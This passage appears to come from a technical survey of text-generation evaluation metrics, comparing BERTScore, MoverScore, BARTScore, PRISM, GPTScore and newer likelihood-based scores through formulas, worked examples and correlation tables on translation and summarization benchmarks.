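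Zhao and colleagues call BERTScore's alignment hard and "one-to-one", and MoverScore's soft and "many-to-one". "Hard" and "soft" make sense, because BERTScore never splits a token's weight. But "one-to-one" doesn't fit BERTScore's formula, which lets any number of tokens share a partner. If anything, it better describes MoverScore when two texts have the same number of equally weighted tokens, because at least one optimal transport plan then pairs each token with a different partner. Zhao and colleagues also call BERTScore a "non-optimized" mover distance, but Chen, Lan and colleagues prove that greedy matching is optimal for a problem with fewer constraints.

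### Does the stricter matching help?

Zhao and colleagues tested MoverScore on the WMT 2017 translations into English from seven languages. MoverScore had an average Pearson correlation of 0.743 with human ratings of single translations, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore's F1. Without the MNLI fine-tuning, MoverScore's average fell to 0.725, so three quarters of its lead came from the fine-tuning. The two metrics still differed in layers, idf weights and preprocessing, so we can't attribute even the remaining 0.006 to optimal transport.

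The choice of vectors mattered far more than any of this. With word2vec, the same transport calculation averaged 0.471, slightly below sentence-level BLEU at 0.481. Switching to BERT without MNLI raised the average to 0.725.

Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They used the same 12-layer BERT and the same translations, added MoverScore's changes step by step, and computed both BERTScore's F1 and the transport distance after each change. The table below shows their correlations, averaged over the seven language pairs. Every row from the third onward uses separate idf weights for candidates and references.

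| Setup | F1 | Transport, single words | Transport, bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, equal weights | 0.717 | 0.698 | 0.705 |
| idf weights from the references | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Separate idf weights | 0.717 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| + power means | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| + MNLI | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| + power means and MNLI | 0.741 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| + power means, MNLI and token removal | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.736 |

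In the plain setup, F1 was ahead of single-word transport for all seven languages. With all the additions, F1 was ahead for five, and the averages differed by only 0.002. Both methods gained about 0.02 from MNLI and power means together, which suggests that the improvement comes from the vectors rather than the matching. Greedy matching had the highest average in the table, 0.741.

Adding idf weights raised transport from 0.698 to 0.713 and left F1 almost unchanged. One likely reason is that, with equal weights, transport must match the full weight of every "the" and "of", whereas with idf weights these words add little to the total distance. This would also fit Chen, Belouadi and Eger's finding that MoverScore is more sensitive to idf weighting than BERTScore is.

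The full setup reached 0.737 for single words here, compared with 0.743 in the MoverScore paper. The difference comes entirely from Finnish and Latvian, the two languages for which Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the published figures. Removing punctuation and word pieces raised the German correlation from 0.686 to 0.708, but lowered the Finnish one from 0.831 to 0.821 and the Latvian one from 0.738 to 0.717.

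Zhang and colleagues created BERTScore, so they had an interest in this result, but an experiment in the MoverScore paper supports it. Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of matching on vectors from BERT's ninth layer, for four of the languages. F1 averaged 0.717, while transport averaged 0.718 with single words and 0.722 with bigrams. Precision alone averaged 0.704 and recall alone 0.695. They concluded that transport is only marginally better, and suggested that contextual vectors already soften greedy matching because each one carries information about the whole sentence.

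Those numbers may also explain why transport can look better in some comparisons. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) tested transport against BERTScore's recall in *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, using the same vectors and no idf weights. With RoBERTa-large, transport averaged 0.739 on the 2017 translations and recall averaged 0.726. But recall checks only one direction, and F1 might have closed the gap, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' test. On the much larger 2018 set, which has noisier ratings, recall alone was level with transport, at 0.440 against 0.438.

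Chen, Ding and colleagues also tested the metrics on sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. Recall's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.025 to 0.033 higher than transport's for all four models tested. Together, the experiments give no good reason to prefer strict transport to F1 when both use the same vectors. Users can get the benefit of MNLI without MoverScore, because Zhang and colleagues' list of models for BERTScore includes a version of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI.

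### The cost of solving the problem

Greedy matching only finds the largest number in each row and column, so its work grows with the square of the text length. Kusner and colleagues give p³ log p as the best average growth rate for solving the full transport problem, where p is the number of distinct words. Going from 25 words to 400 would multiply the work of greedy matching by 256 and that of transport by about 7,600. The difference matters mainly for long documents.

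Kusner and colleagues avoided much of this computation when searching for similar documents. Dropping a constraint can't increase the minimum distance, so the larger of the two one-sided distances is a lower bound on the full distance. If this bound is too high, a program can discard the document without computing the full distance. On some collections, this eliminated up to 95% of the documents. This shortcut doesn't help with grading, because every candidate needs a score.

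Zhao and colleagues provide a second version of their software that uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT. They recommend it to users who care about speed, but users need the original version with the MNLI model to reproduce the published results.

Chen, Ding and colleagues speed up the transport step by adding a term that rewards plans for spreading weight over several partners, with a "temperature" that controls how much. An algorithm can solve this version approximately by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the flow matrix, and the time per pass grows only with the square of the text length. They also centre the vectors by subtracting the batch's average word vector before comparing words. BERT-like models tend to give even unrelated words similar vectors, and centring removes much of what those vectors share. BERTScore's rescaling addresses a similar problem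 but only changes the scale of the final score, whereas centring can change which words match and how texts rank.

With both changes, the average correlation for RoBERTa-large on the 2017 translations was 0.771, compared with 0.745 for strict transport with centring and 0.750 for recall with centring. A softened form of transport may therefore be worth using, although this experiment again left out F1. A single pass of the algorithm usually gave the best correlation, even though the algorithm needs more passes to converge. One pass makes the weights add up exactly for only one of the two texts, so correlations were usually better when the other text's weights added up only approximately.

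### Letting some weight stay unmatched

Strict transport can force bad matches. Chen, Lan and colleagues use the reference "The boy in a coat" and the candidate "The young man in a slicker". With equal weights, each of the candidate's six words has a weight of 1/6, and each of the reference's five words can receive 1/5. If "man" is matched to "boy" first, "boy" can receive only another 1/30, which is a fifth of the weight of "young". The rest has to go to words such as "in" and "coat", or displace other words from their closest matches. The candidate therefore loses points for using two words where the reference uses one.

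Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Robust Document Distance with Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao metric* that Word Mover's Distance can exaggerate the difference in meaning between two documents when one is more detailed than the other. Both teams turned to unbalanced optimal transport, which replaces the fixed constraints with penalties, so some weight can stay where it is.

Chen, Lan and colleagues call their version Lazy-EMD. It has a separate penalty for each text, and the user can set the strength of each. If both penalties are infinite, the result is ordinary transport. If the candidate's penalty is infinite and the reference's is zero, the result is BERTScore's precision matching, and swapping the two gives recall. Settings in between let a word match several words in the other text without placing all its weight.

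Greedy matching has its own difficulty with paraphrases of unequal length, because a token can match only one word of a longer phrase. In another of their examples, the reference is "The young man in a slicker", and people would prefer "The boy in a coat" to "The man in a coat". BERTScore's F1 reverses that order, with 0.9489 for the first and 0.9507 for the second. Lazy-EMD, for which lower is better, orders them correctly but by a tiny margin, with 0.0533 for the first and 0.0553 for the second.

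On the 2018 translation data, Lazy-EMD agreed with human ratings better than strict transport did for all 14 combinations of language and direction. Compared with BERTScore's F1, its average Kendall's τ was slightly lower for translations into English (0.363 against 0.365) and slightly higher for translations out of English (0.520 against 0.512). Strict transport averaged 0.355 into English and 0.504 out of English.

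Leaving weight unmatched is also risky in grading, because an addition or omission may be the error that a metric should catch. Chen, Lan and colleagues derive a formula for the simplest case, a reference of one word. A candidate word's share of the flow shrinks exponentially with its cost, and the final score counts only the cost of the flow that remains. If the candidate's penalty strength is 0.1, a word with a cost of 0.4 keeps only about a twentieth as much weight as an equally weighted word with a cost of 0.1. It then adds about a fifth as much to the distance, so an irrelevant word could lower a candidate's score less than a near-synonym would.

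## How does BARTScore turn likelihood into a score?

BARTScore gives BART one text as input and measures the probability BART assigns to the other. A good summary should be fairly probable given the article, as should a good translation given the reference. The reference should also be probable given a good candidate.

At each position in the text being scored, BARTScore looks up the probability BART assigns to the token that actually comes next. It then continues from that token, even if BART gave another one a higher probability, so BART generates no text of its own during scoring.

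### The formula

Let x be the input and y the text being scored, with tokens y₁ to yₘ. BARTScore is the average log-likelihood per token:

BARTScore(y given x) = (1/m) × the sum, over all positions t, of ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms, and therefore the scores, are at most 0. Scores closer to 0 are better. Suppose BART receives the reference "people like foreign cars" as input and gives the tokens of the candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" these invented probabilities.

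| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| consumers | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| prefer | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| imported | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| cars | 0.6 | −0.511 |

The logarithms add up to −2.343, and dividing by four gives a score of −0.586. The exponential of the score is 0.557, the geometric mean of the four probabilities. The candidate therefore scores the same as a text in which every token has a probability of about 56%.

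If the candidate had "avoid" instead of "prefer", with a probability of 0.02, the score would fall to −1.335, assuming the later probabilities stay the same. In practice they would change too, because the decoder takes the new word as input. The error lowers the sum by ln(0.4/0.02), or about 3.0, whatever the length of the text, but the average spreads that loss over all the tokens. In a 40-token text, the same error would lower the score by only 0.075. Three correct but unusual words would lower that text's score by more, 0.082, if each had a probability of 0.2 where a more common word would have had 0.6.

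The main formula in the BARTScore paper is a sum with equal weights, which could give either a total or an average. Yuan and colleagues describe an average in the notes to their software. A total would penalise length because every extra token adds another negative number. A text twice as long as the example, with equally probable tokens, would have a total of −4.69 instead of −2.34. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a mathematics benchmark from 2026, also divides by length when it ranks answer options by likelihood, because a short option such as "(0,0)" would otherwise have an advantage.

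Averaging has the opposite weakness, because predictable filler raises the score. Adding four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each to the four-token example would raise its score from −0.586 to −0.346.

### The four directions

BARTScore can measure different qualities depending on which text goes into BART and which one it scores. Yuan and colleagues define four versions.

| Version | Input | Text scored | Intended use |
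|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Source | Candidate | Factuality, relevance, coherence, fluency |
| Precision | Reference | Candidate | Whether the reference supports the candidate |
| Recall | Candidate | Reference | How much of the reference's content the candidate covers |
| F score | Each in turn | The other | Informativeness, adequacy |

The earlier captions show how precision and recall differ. If the reference is "man walks two dogs" and the candidate is "man walks", the recall score falls because the model has to predict "two" and "dogs" from an input that contains neither. If the candidate is "man walks two dogs outside", the unexpected token "outside" lowers precision.

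The faithfulness version needs no reference. Its score also reflects fluency, because an ungrammatical token is improbable even when the source supports its meaning. This makes a low score hard to interpret, since it could come from a false statement, clumsy grammar or a rare word.

BARTScore's F score is the plain average of precision and recall, whereas BERTScore's F1 is their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of two positive scores lies closer to the lower one, so it penalises imbalance. With negative scores, it lies closer to the higher one. For −1 and −3, the harmonic mean is −1.5, while the plain average is −2.

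In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues chose the version to suit the human ratings. They used recall when people had counted how many of the reference's facts a summary covered, faithfulness for most other summary ratings, and the F score for translation and for descriptions generated from data.

Users can easily pick the wrong direction. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) describes a system that corrects false claims and uses BARTScore to check how well the evidence supports each correction. But its formula takes the claim as input and scores the evidence, which is the recall direction. In one example, the corrected claim is "Exit the King is by Eugène Ionesco", and the evidence adds that he wrote the play in French in 1962. The evidence fully supports the claim, but the claim doesn't help BART predict the language or the year, so those words lower the score. Scoring the claim given the evidence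 would avoid this problem.

### Fine-tuned versions and prompts

Plain BART was trained to restore damaged documents, not to summarize long articles, so Yuan and colleagues also tested a publicly available BART fine-tuned on articles and summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. They created a third version by training that model further on 30,000 pairs from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases. This extra training took less than an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

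Paraphrase training improved BARTScore's agreement with human ratings when it compared a translation with a reference, where both texts should mean the same thing. But a summary is not a paraphrase of its article, and the same training lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.8% when the task was to pick the factually correct one of two summary sentences.

Yuan and colleagues also tried two other encoder-decoders, T5 and PEGASUS, and report no improvement over BART. This largely holds for the versions fine-tuned on news summaries, where BART did best for six of the seven languages in the translation test and PEGASUS was slightly ahead for Russian. Without fine-tuning, however, the smaller T5 model they tested beat BART for six of the seven, so BART's advantage seems to depend on the fine-tuning.

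A prompt is a short phrase added to the end of the input or the start of the scored text. Yuan and colleagues started with "in summary" and "in other words" and collected synonyms, which gave them 70 phrases for comparing a source with a candidate and 34 for comparing a candidate with a reference. For summaries and data descriptions, they scored each text with every phrase in the relevant set and averaged the scores. Almost all the phrases helped with ratings of content overlap, but only a few helped with factuality, and the effect on fluency and coherence was unpredictable.

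The paper's formula for combining prompts includes the prompt phrase's own tokens in the average, so an improbable phrase at the start favours longer candidates. Suppose a two-token phrase adds −10 to the sum, and two candidates for the same source, one of ten tokens and one of twenty, both average −1 without it. With the phrase, the ten-token candidate scores −1.67 and the twenty-token candidate scores −1.36.

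Running every phrase for translation would have taken too long, so Yuan and colleagues used only "Such as". Choosing it with human ratings barely compromises the claim to be zero-shot, because a choice among 34 phrases can add at most about five bits of information from those ratings to the metric (log₂ 34 ≈ 5.1). The phrase also made little difference on the 2019 translations, raising Kendall's τ by 0.033 for German and changing it by 0.005 or less for the other six languages.

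The human ratings influenced the summarization results with prompts more directly. For each dataset, Yuan and colleagues added the prompt phrases to the version of BART that had performed best against the same ratings they used for testing. Someone with a new kind of text and no ratings can't choose a version that way.

### PRISM, the earlier likelihood metric

Before BARTScore, Thompson and Post (2020) introduced PRISM, another likelihood-based metric, in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*. PRISM scores a translation by its probability as a paraphrase of the reference. They compared a sum of log-probabilities with an average, and the average did slightly better on their development data.

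Their example uses the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The table gives PRISM's average log-probability and a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score for each of five candidates.

| Candidate | PRISM | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Jason went to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.13 | 100.0 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 70.8 |
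| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 |

PRISM ranks the correct paraphrase above the sentence with the wrong city, and BLEU does the opposite. But PRISM gives its lowest score to the sentence that only lacks "to" and "the", which still has the right meaning. The penalty for each missing word falls on the word after it, with −7.21 for "school" and −4.81 for "University". "Berlin" gets −10.34, a larger penalty than either of these but smaller than their sum, −12.02.

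PRISM's final score averages the score of the candidate given the reference and the score of the reference given the candidate, as BARTScore's F score does. Thompson and Post noticed that their model penalised added information more heavily than missing information when it scored only the candidate, and including the second direction compensates for this.

PRISM uses a translation model with about 745 million parameters, which Thompson and Post trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. To score a Czech translation, they have it "translate" from Czech to Czech, a task that was not part of its training. They wanted a model that would treat an exact copy of the reference as the best output, and paraphrase generators are less suitable because they learn to change the wording. When Thompson and Post had both kinds of model rewrite sentences, PRISM's output had a BLEU score of 82.8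 against the input, compared with 31.9 for a paraphrase generator trained on ParaBank2.

Training on ParaBank2 still helped BARTScore, likely in part because Yuan and colleagues used only 30,000 pairs, compared with about 50 million for the paraphrase generator, and started from a model that had already learned to reproduce its input. The bias may also matter less than expected. The generator's scores barely varied among candidates very close to the reference, but such candidates made up only about 8.5% of the test data, and PRISM's lead over the generator was usually not statistically significant.

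However, learning to restore text is not enough by itself for a model to score text well. Thompson and Post tested mBART, a multilingual relative of BART that was not trained to translate, and it did significantly worse than PRISM for most language pairs. Plain BART later also trailed PRISM, but the version with both rounds of fine-tuning beat PRISM for five of seven languages.

When it has a reference, a likelihood metric can grade systems that write better than its own model. PRISM's model translated Chinese into English about 19 BLEU points worse than the best system in the 2019 competition, yet PRISM graded that competition's translations as well as the best earlier metrics did. Without references, it did significantly worse for every language pair except German to Czech, the only pair where its model translated better than the best competing system.

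Yuan and colleagues see PRISM's reliance on paraphrasing as a limitation, because an article and its summary do not mean the same thing. BARTScore uses the same basic calculation as PRISM, but it can use existing public models instead of one trained from scratch, and it adds prompts.

### Correcting the candidate first

People who grade translations in detail often mark each error as major or minor. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, tried to build this distinction into BARTScore. Their version, BARTScore++, repairs the obvious errors in a candidate and measures how much the score improves:

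1. Check whether the candidate is too poor to repair. If so, skip the repair.
2. Find the token with the lowest probability.
3. Take the ten tokens BART considers most probable at that position. Try inserting each one, replacing the bad token with each one, and deleting the bad token.
4. Keep the version with the highest BARTScore, and repeat until the score stops improving or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

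In the paper's example, the reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore." and the candidate is "Jerry goes to bookstore happily." The program replaces "Jerry" with "Mike", which raises the score from −3.89 to −2.59, and then deletes "happily", which raises it to −1.45. It does not add the missing "the".

The gain from the repair, here 2.44, is the distance due to explicit errors. The distance due to implicit errors is the remaining gap between the repaired sentence's score and the reference's score given itself. BARTScore++ is the negative of a weighted average of the two distances. If the reference's score given itself were −0.45 (an invented figure), the implicit distance would be 1.00, and equal weights would give −(0.5 × 2.44 + 0.5 × 1.00) = −1.72.

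However, the repair changes the result only when one kind of error has more weight than the other. With equal weights, the two distances always add up to the gap between the original candidate and the reference (3.44 in this example), wherever the repaired sentence falls between them.

Lu and colleagues varied the weights on Chinese-to-English translations with detailed human ratings, using six groups of systems, from the top three to the top eight. Equal weights gave the highest Kendall's τ for three of the groups and came within 0.006 of the best for the other three. Much of the benefit on these data may therefore come from subtracting the reference's own score, which adjusts for references to which BART assigns low probability even as copies. Subtracting that score would take far less computing time than the repairs, which took between 1.33 and 2.17 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics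 card.

Dividing the reference's own score by the candidate's can also make BARTScore easier to interpret. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), on chatbots for chip designers, does this to get a number between 0 and 1. If the reference scores −0.5 given itself and the candidate scores −2, the result is 0.25. The result can exceed 1, though, if BART gives a candidate a higher average probability than a copy of the reference.

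Repairs also depend on how BART identifies errors. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the program can make false corrections, because BART may give a high probability to text that the reference does not support.

### GPTScore and written instructions

BARTScore users choose which quality to measure mainly by changing the direction of scoring, so there is no separate setting for whether a reply is interesting, for example. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) instead states the quality in an instruction, such as "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary". The metric gives a large language model the source and this instruction, then measures the log-likelihood of the candidate as the continuation. Users can also add a few worked examples. Fu and colleagues tested this on 22 qualities with 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters.

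The instructions had only a modest effect. Averaged over 19 models, they raised the Spearman correlation for five qualities of summaries by 0.009 to 0.024. Worked examples helped more with the fluency of translations, raising the average correlation from 0.111 to 0.160, but they slightly lowered it for the informativeness of restaurant descriptions.

One likely reason is that GPTScore measures how probable a text is after a request for fluent writing, rather than having the model judge whether the text is fluent. That probability depends mostly on the topic and the wording. A request for an "interesting" reply may make interesting replies slightly more probable but still leave a dull, common reply more probable than a witty or unusual one.

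Further training on human feedback also had mixed effects. Fu and colleagues compared two GPT-3 models of the same size, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, and only the second had this training. The average correlation with ratings of whole conversations was 0.543 for the older model and 0.135 for the newer one. The gap was much smaller on single replies, at 0.383 against 0.328, and the newer model did better on summaries. Fu and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Training a model to give answers that people like may make its probabilities a worse guide to the quality of text that other systems wrote, but that would not explain the result for summaries.

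### Likelihood scoring in 2025 and 2026

BART and GPT-3 compute each token's probability from only the input and the tokens before it. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffScore* that this scores early tokens unfairly because they have less context. Their metric uses LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. DiffScore hides a random share of the candidate's tokens, averages the log-probabilities of the hidden ones, and repeats this with 20 random patterns.

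DiffScore's average scores varied much less between positions than BARTScore's (a standard deviation of 2.31 against 5.61). A fixed penalty on early positions would affect all candidates of the same length equally, so less variation isn't by itself evidence of better grading. Lai and colleagues also report better agreement with human ratings, but the gain on translations was small, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.356 against 0.342. They fine-tuned LLaDA on the same news summaries as BARTScore's model, but LLaDA is about twenty times the size of BART, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of two-sided context.

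Lai and colleagues also subtract the candidate's score without the source from its score with the source. The difference measures how much the source helps to predict the candidate, and it removes much of the effect of fluency and rare words. They tested this on fluent but irrelevant summaries and on clumsy but relevant ones. With BARTScore, the difference was −0.26 for the irrelevant summaries and +2.27 for the relevant ones, a wider gap than DiffScore's +0.11 and +1.77. BARTScore users can therefore apply this correction without changing models.

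*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a model's own answers. It measures the model's confidence by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is the exponential of an average like BARTScore's. The average depends on which tokens it includes. About four-fifths of the generated tokens were formatting or a longer explanation, so the main score covers only the answer's tokens.

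BARTScore and GPTScore use the probability of the text being graded, but a language-model judge can instead use the token probabilities of the grades it might give. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT grades research from 1* to 4*, and the method reads the probabilities of the alternative grades. If 4* had a probability of 0.3, 3* of 0.5 and 2* of 0.2, a weighted average would give 3.1 rather than 3. A judge of this kind can give a high grade to a text to which it assigns a very low probability.

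A likelihood metric needs the probability of every token in a text that the model didn't generate. This is easy to get from a model with public weights, but many commercial services don't provide it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used likelihoods only for open models and had the closed ones write out their answers. ChatGPT's interface returned the five most probable tokens at each step of its own reply, which was enough to recover most of the probability of a grade but not to compute a BARTScore for an arbitrary text.

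## How closely do the scores follow human ratings?

In tests from 2021, BERTScore, MoverScore and BARTScore followed human ratings only moderately well, and none was the best on every task. The most recent evidence is on translation, where the best language-model judges now follow human ratings much more closely than BERTScore does. The 2024 and 2025 WMT competitions for translation metrics did not include MoverScore or BARTScore, so most of the evidence about those two is older.

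### Translations in 2021

Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with other metrics on individual translations into English from seven languages in WMT 2019. The table gives Kendall's τ, averaged over the languages. The last column shows (1 + τ)/2, which is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do if there are no ties. COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics, and chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words.

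| Metric | Average τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.206 | 60% |
| chrF | 0.261 | 63% |
| BARTScore, plain | 0.281 | 64% |
| BERTScore | 0.317 | 66% |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries | 0.317 | 66% |
| BLEURT | 0.325 | 66% |
| PRISM | 0.326 | 66% |
| BARTScore, also fine-tuned on paraphrases | 0.331 | 67% |
| BARTScore, with both and a prompt | 0.337 | 67% |
| COMET | 0.339 | 67% |

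Guessing would get half the pairs right. COMET gets about seven more pairs in a hundred right than BLEU does, and the best version of BARTScore gets one more right than BERTScore does. Every metric in the table gets about a third of the pairs wrong, though noise in the human ratings may account for some of these errors.

Plain BARTScore did clearly worse than BERTScore and matched it only after fine-tuning on news summaries. The best BARTScore version led BERTScore by 0.020, but that lead depends heavily on German, where τ was 0.238 for BARTScore and 0.190 for BERTScore. BERTScore did slightly better on Russian.

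BARTScore with all its additions almost matched COMET, which was trained on human ratings, and beat it for three of the seven languages. This was a strong result for a zero-shot metric in 2021. The table leaves out MoverScore, but on the 2017 translations its matching method did about as well as BERTScore's when both used the same vectors.

### Summaries in 2021

Yuan and colleagues also used three sets of summaries with human ratings. SummEval has summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, rated for coherence, factuality, fluency and informativeness. For REALSumm, people counted how many of the reference's facts each summary covered. NeR18 has 60 articles from the Newsroom dataset, each with summaries from seven methods. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

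| Ratings | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | MoverScore | BARTScore, plain | BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.159 | 0.322 | 0.448 |
| SummEval, factuality | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0.157 | 0.311 | 0.382 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.115 | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.356 |
| SummEval, informativeness | 0.326 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.264 | 0.356 |
| REALSumm, coverage | 0.498 | 0.440 | 0.372 | 0.441 | 0.475 |
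| NeR18, coherence | 0.095 | 0.147 | 0.161 | 0.679 | 0.653 |
| NeR18, fluency | 0.104 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.670 | 0.640 |
| NeR18, informativeness | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.188 | 0.646 | 0.616 |
| NeR18, relevance | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.604 | 0.567 |

On SummEval, plain BARTScore followed human ratings more closely than BERTScore and MoverScore did for coherence, factuality and fluency, but less closely for informativeness. On REALSumm, ROUGE-1, which only counts shared single words, beat all three metrics. BARTScore came closest, with a correlation of 0.488 after fine-tuning and prompts. ROUGE-1 probably did well partly because a summary that covers a fact from the reference usually repeats its names and numbers, so counting shared words measures coverage fairly directly.

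Averaged over all nine rows, the correlation with human ratings was 0.465 for plain BARTScore, 0.217 for BERTScore and 0.200 for MoverScore. But almost 90% of BARTScore's lead over BERTScore comes from the four NeR18 rows. On the other five rows, the averages were 0.317, 0.268 and 0.227 respectively.

Yuan and colleagues point out that NeR18 has only seven systems, whose quality is easy to distinguish. A metric can therefore get a high correlation by telling the systems apart, even if it grades summaries from the same system badly. But BERTScore and MoverScore had correlations below 0.2 on the same summaries, so this can't fully explain BARTScore's lead.

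### Did the metrics read the same texts?

Another likely reason for the gap is that BARTScore was given the source article, while BERTScore and MoverScore probably were not. On SummEval and NeR18, Yuan and colleagues used BARTScore's faithfulness version, which scores the summary given the source. They ran each metric's official code, and their overview of existing metrics lists BERTScore and MoverScore only as ways to compare a candidate with a reference.

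Whether a metric uses the source matters most for factuality, which depends on whether the source supports each statement. Suppose an article says that a fire destroyed twelve homes and injured two people, and the reference summary mentions only the homes. A candidate summary that adds the two injuries is correct, but a metric that uses only the reference has nothing to match them with. If the candidate instead said that nine people were injured, the reference would contain no direct evidence of the error.

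PRISM, the other likelihood metric, also had high correlations on NeR18, between 0.532 and 0.573. According to the overview, PRISM can use either the source or the reference. The high correlations could therefore come from measuring likelihood, from using the article, or from both. Giving BERTScore the article as its "reference" would have helped to separate these explanations.

On three tests, both BARTScore and BERTScore compared the candidate with a reference. Plain BARTScore had no clear advantage on any of them.

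| Test | BERTScore | BARTScore, plain | BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2019 translations (Kendall) | 0.317 | 0.281 | 0.317 |
| REALSumm coverage (Spearman) | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.475 |
| Descriptions generated from data (Spearman) | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.228 |

With the same kind of input, BARTScore's advantage came from fine-tuning rather than from likelihood scoring alone. Fine-tuning on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail also raised all four SummEval correlations, but SummEval's articles come from that same dataset. The fine-tuning lowered all four correlations on NeR18, which comes from another dataset. Yuan and colleagues suggest that plain BARTScore was already so good on NeR18 that there was little room for improvement. What the model learned from CNN/Daily Mail may also transfer poorly to other news summaries.

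In the paper's main result, BARTScore did best in 16 of 22 test settings, counting the best of its several versions in each. Plain BARTScore beat every rival in only 7 settings, four of which use the NeR18 ratings.

### Descriptions generated from data

All three metrics correlated weakly with human ratings of informativeness for short restaurant and hotel descriptions that dialogue systems had written from structured data. Yuan and colleagues tested them on three datasets of 202, 398 and 581 samples. The average Spearman correlation was 0.193 for BERTScore, 0.203 for MoverScore and 0.190 for plain BARTScore, compared with 0.156 for ROUGE-1. The best version of BARTScore, which used fine-tuning and prompts, reached 0.270, so its ranking accounts for about 7% of the variance in the human ranks (0.270² = 0.073).

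Descriptions generated from tables of data may be hard to grade because they are short and full of specific details. If a hotel description omits the price range the user asked for, the rest of the sentence can still match the reference almost perfectly. The references also give only indirect evidence about the data, and none of the three metrics has a natural way to check a description against the table itself.

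### What happens when all the systems are good?

A metric's correlation with human ratings usually falls when we leave out the weaker systems. Suppose its score equals a system's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the systems' true qualities have a standard deviation of 10, Pearson's r is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. If we keep only the best systems and their true qualities have a standard deviation of 2, r falls to 2/√(2² + 5²), or 0.37. The metric is as accurate as before, but its errors are now larger than most of the differences between systems.

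Yuan and colleagues repeated the WMT 2019 comparison with only the top-scoring translation systems. BARTScore's agreement with human ratings fell more gradually than that of other metrics, and it stayed ahead of all but COMET. It was also the most stable across references of different lengths. However, the test covers systems from 2019, and translation systems have improved a great deal since.

### Translation metrics since 2024

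WMT's more recent competitions test metrics on the output of large language models. In 2024, the organisers compared 26 metrics on English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese translations, and linguists marked the errors in each translation by severity. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, rank the metrics by an average of two measures:

- The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, checks whether the metric and the human ratings give similar evidence that one system is better than another. For each pair of systems, it computes a p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, then subtracts the absolute difference from 1. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.10, the metric gets 0.92 for that pair.
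- The segment-level measure takes pairs of translations of the same source and counts how often the metric agrees with people on which is better. It treats very close metric scores as ties, so a metric can also get credit for recognising that two translations are equally good.

The 2025 competition used the same two measures on more languages, but the 2026 competition changed the segment-level measure. The figures in this table are therefore comparable only within a column.

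| Metric | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words | 0.593 | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| BERTScore | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.677 |
| COMET-22 (trained) | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| Best official language-model judge | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.830 |

In 2024, BERTScore scored slightly higher than the n-gram metrics but far lower than COMET-22. It was about halfway between the lowest score, 0.513, and the highest, 0.725. The highest went to a combination of several metrics, and the lowest to a dummy metric that uses only the source text and so gives every translation of it the same score.

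It did worse on single translations than this average suggests. For English–German, its segment-level accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.429 for the dummy and 0.542 for the best metric. For Japanese–Chinese, the three figures were 0.451, 0.435 and 0.561. For English–Spanish, all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689, so the data could hardly distinguish them at this level.

The 2024 results also include an updated version of PRISM, the closest available test of BARTScore's approach with a modern model. It scored 0.642 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.646 with the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model barely improved the score, and both versions stayed well behind COMET-22. This suggests that replacing BART with a bigger model would not be enough to make BARTScore competitive on translations.

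### Why did BERTScore beat COMET in 2025?

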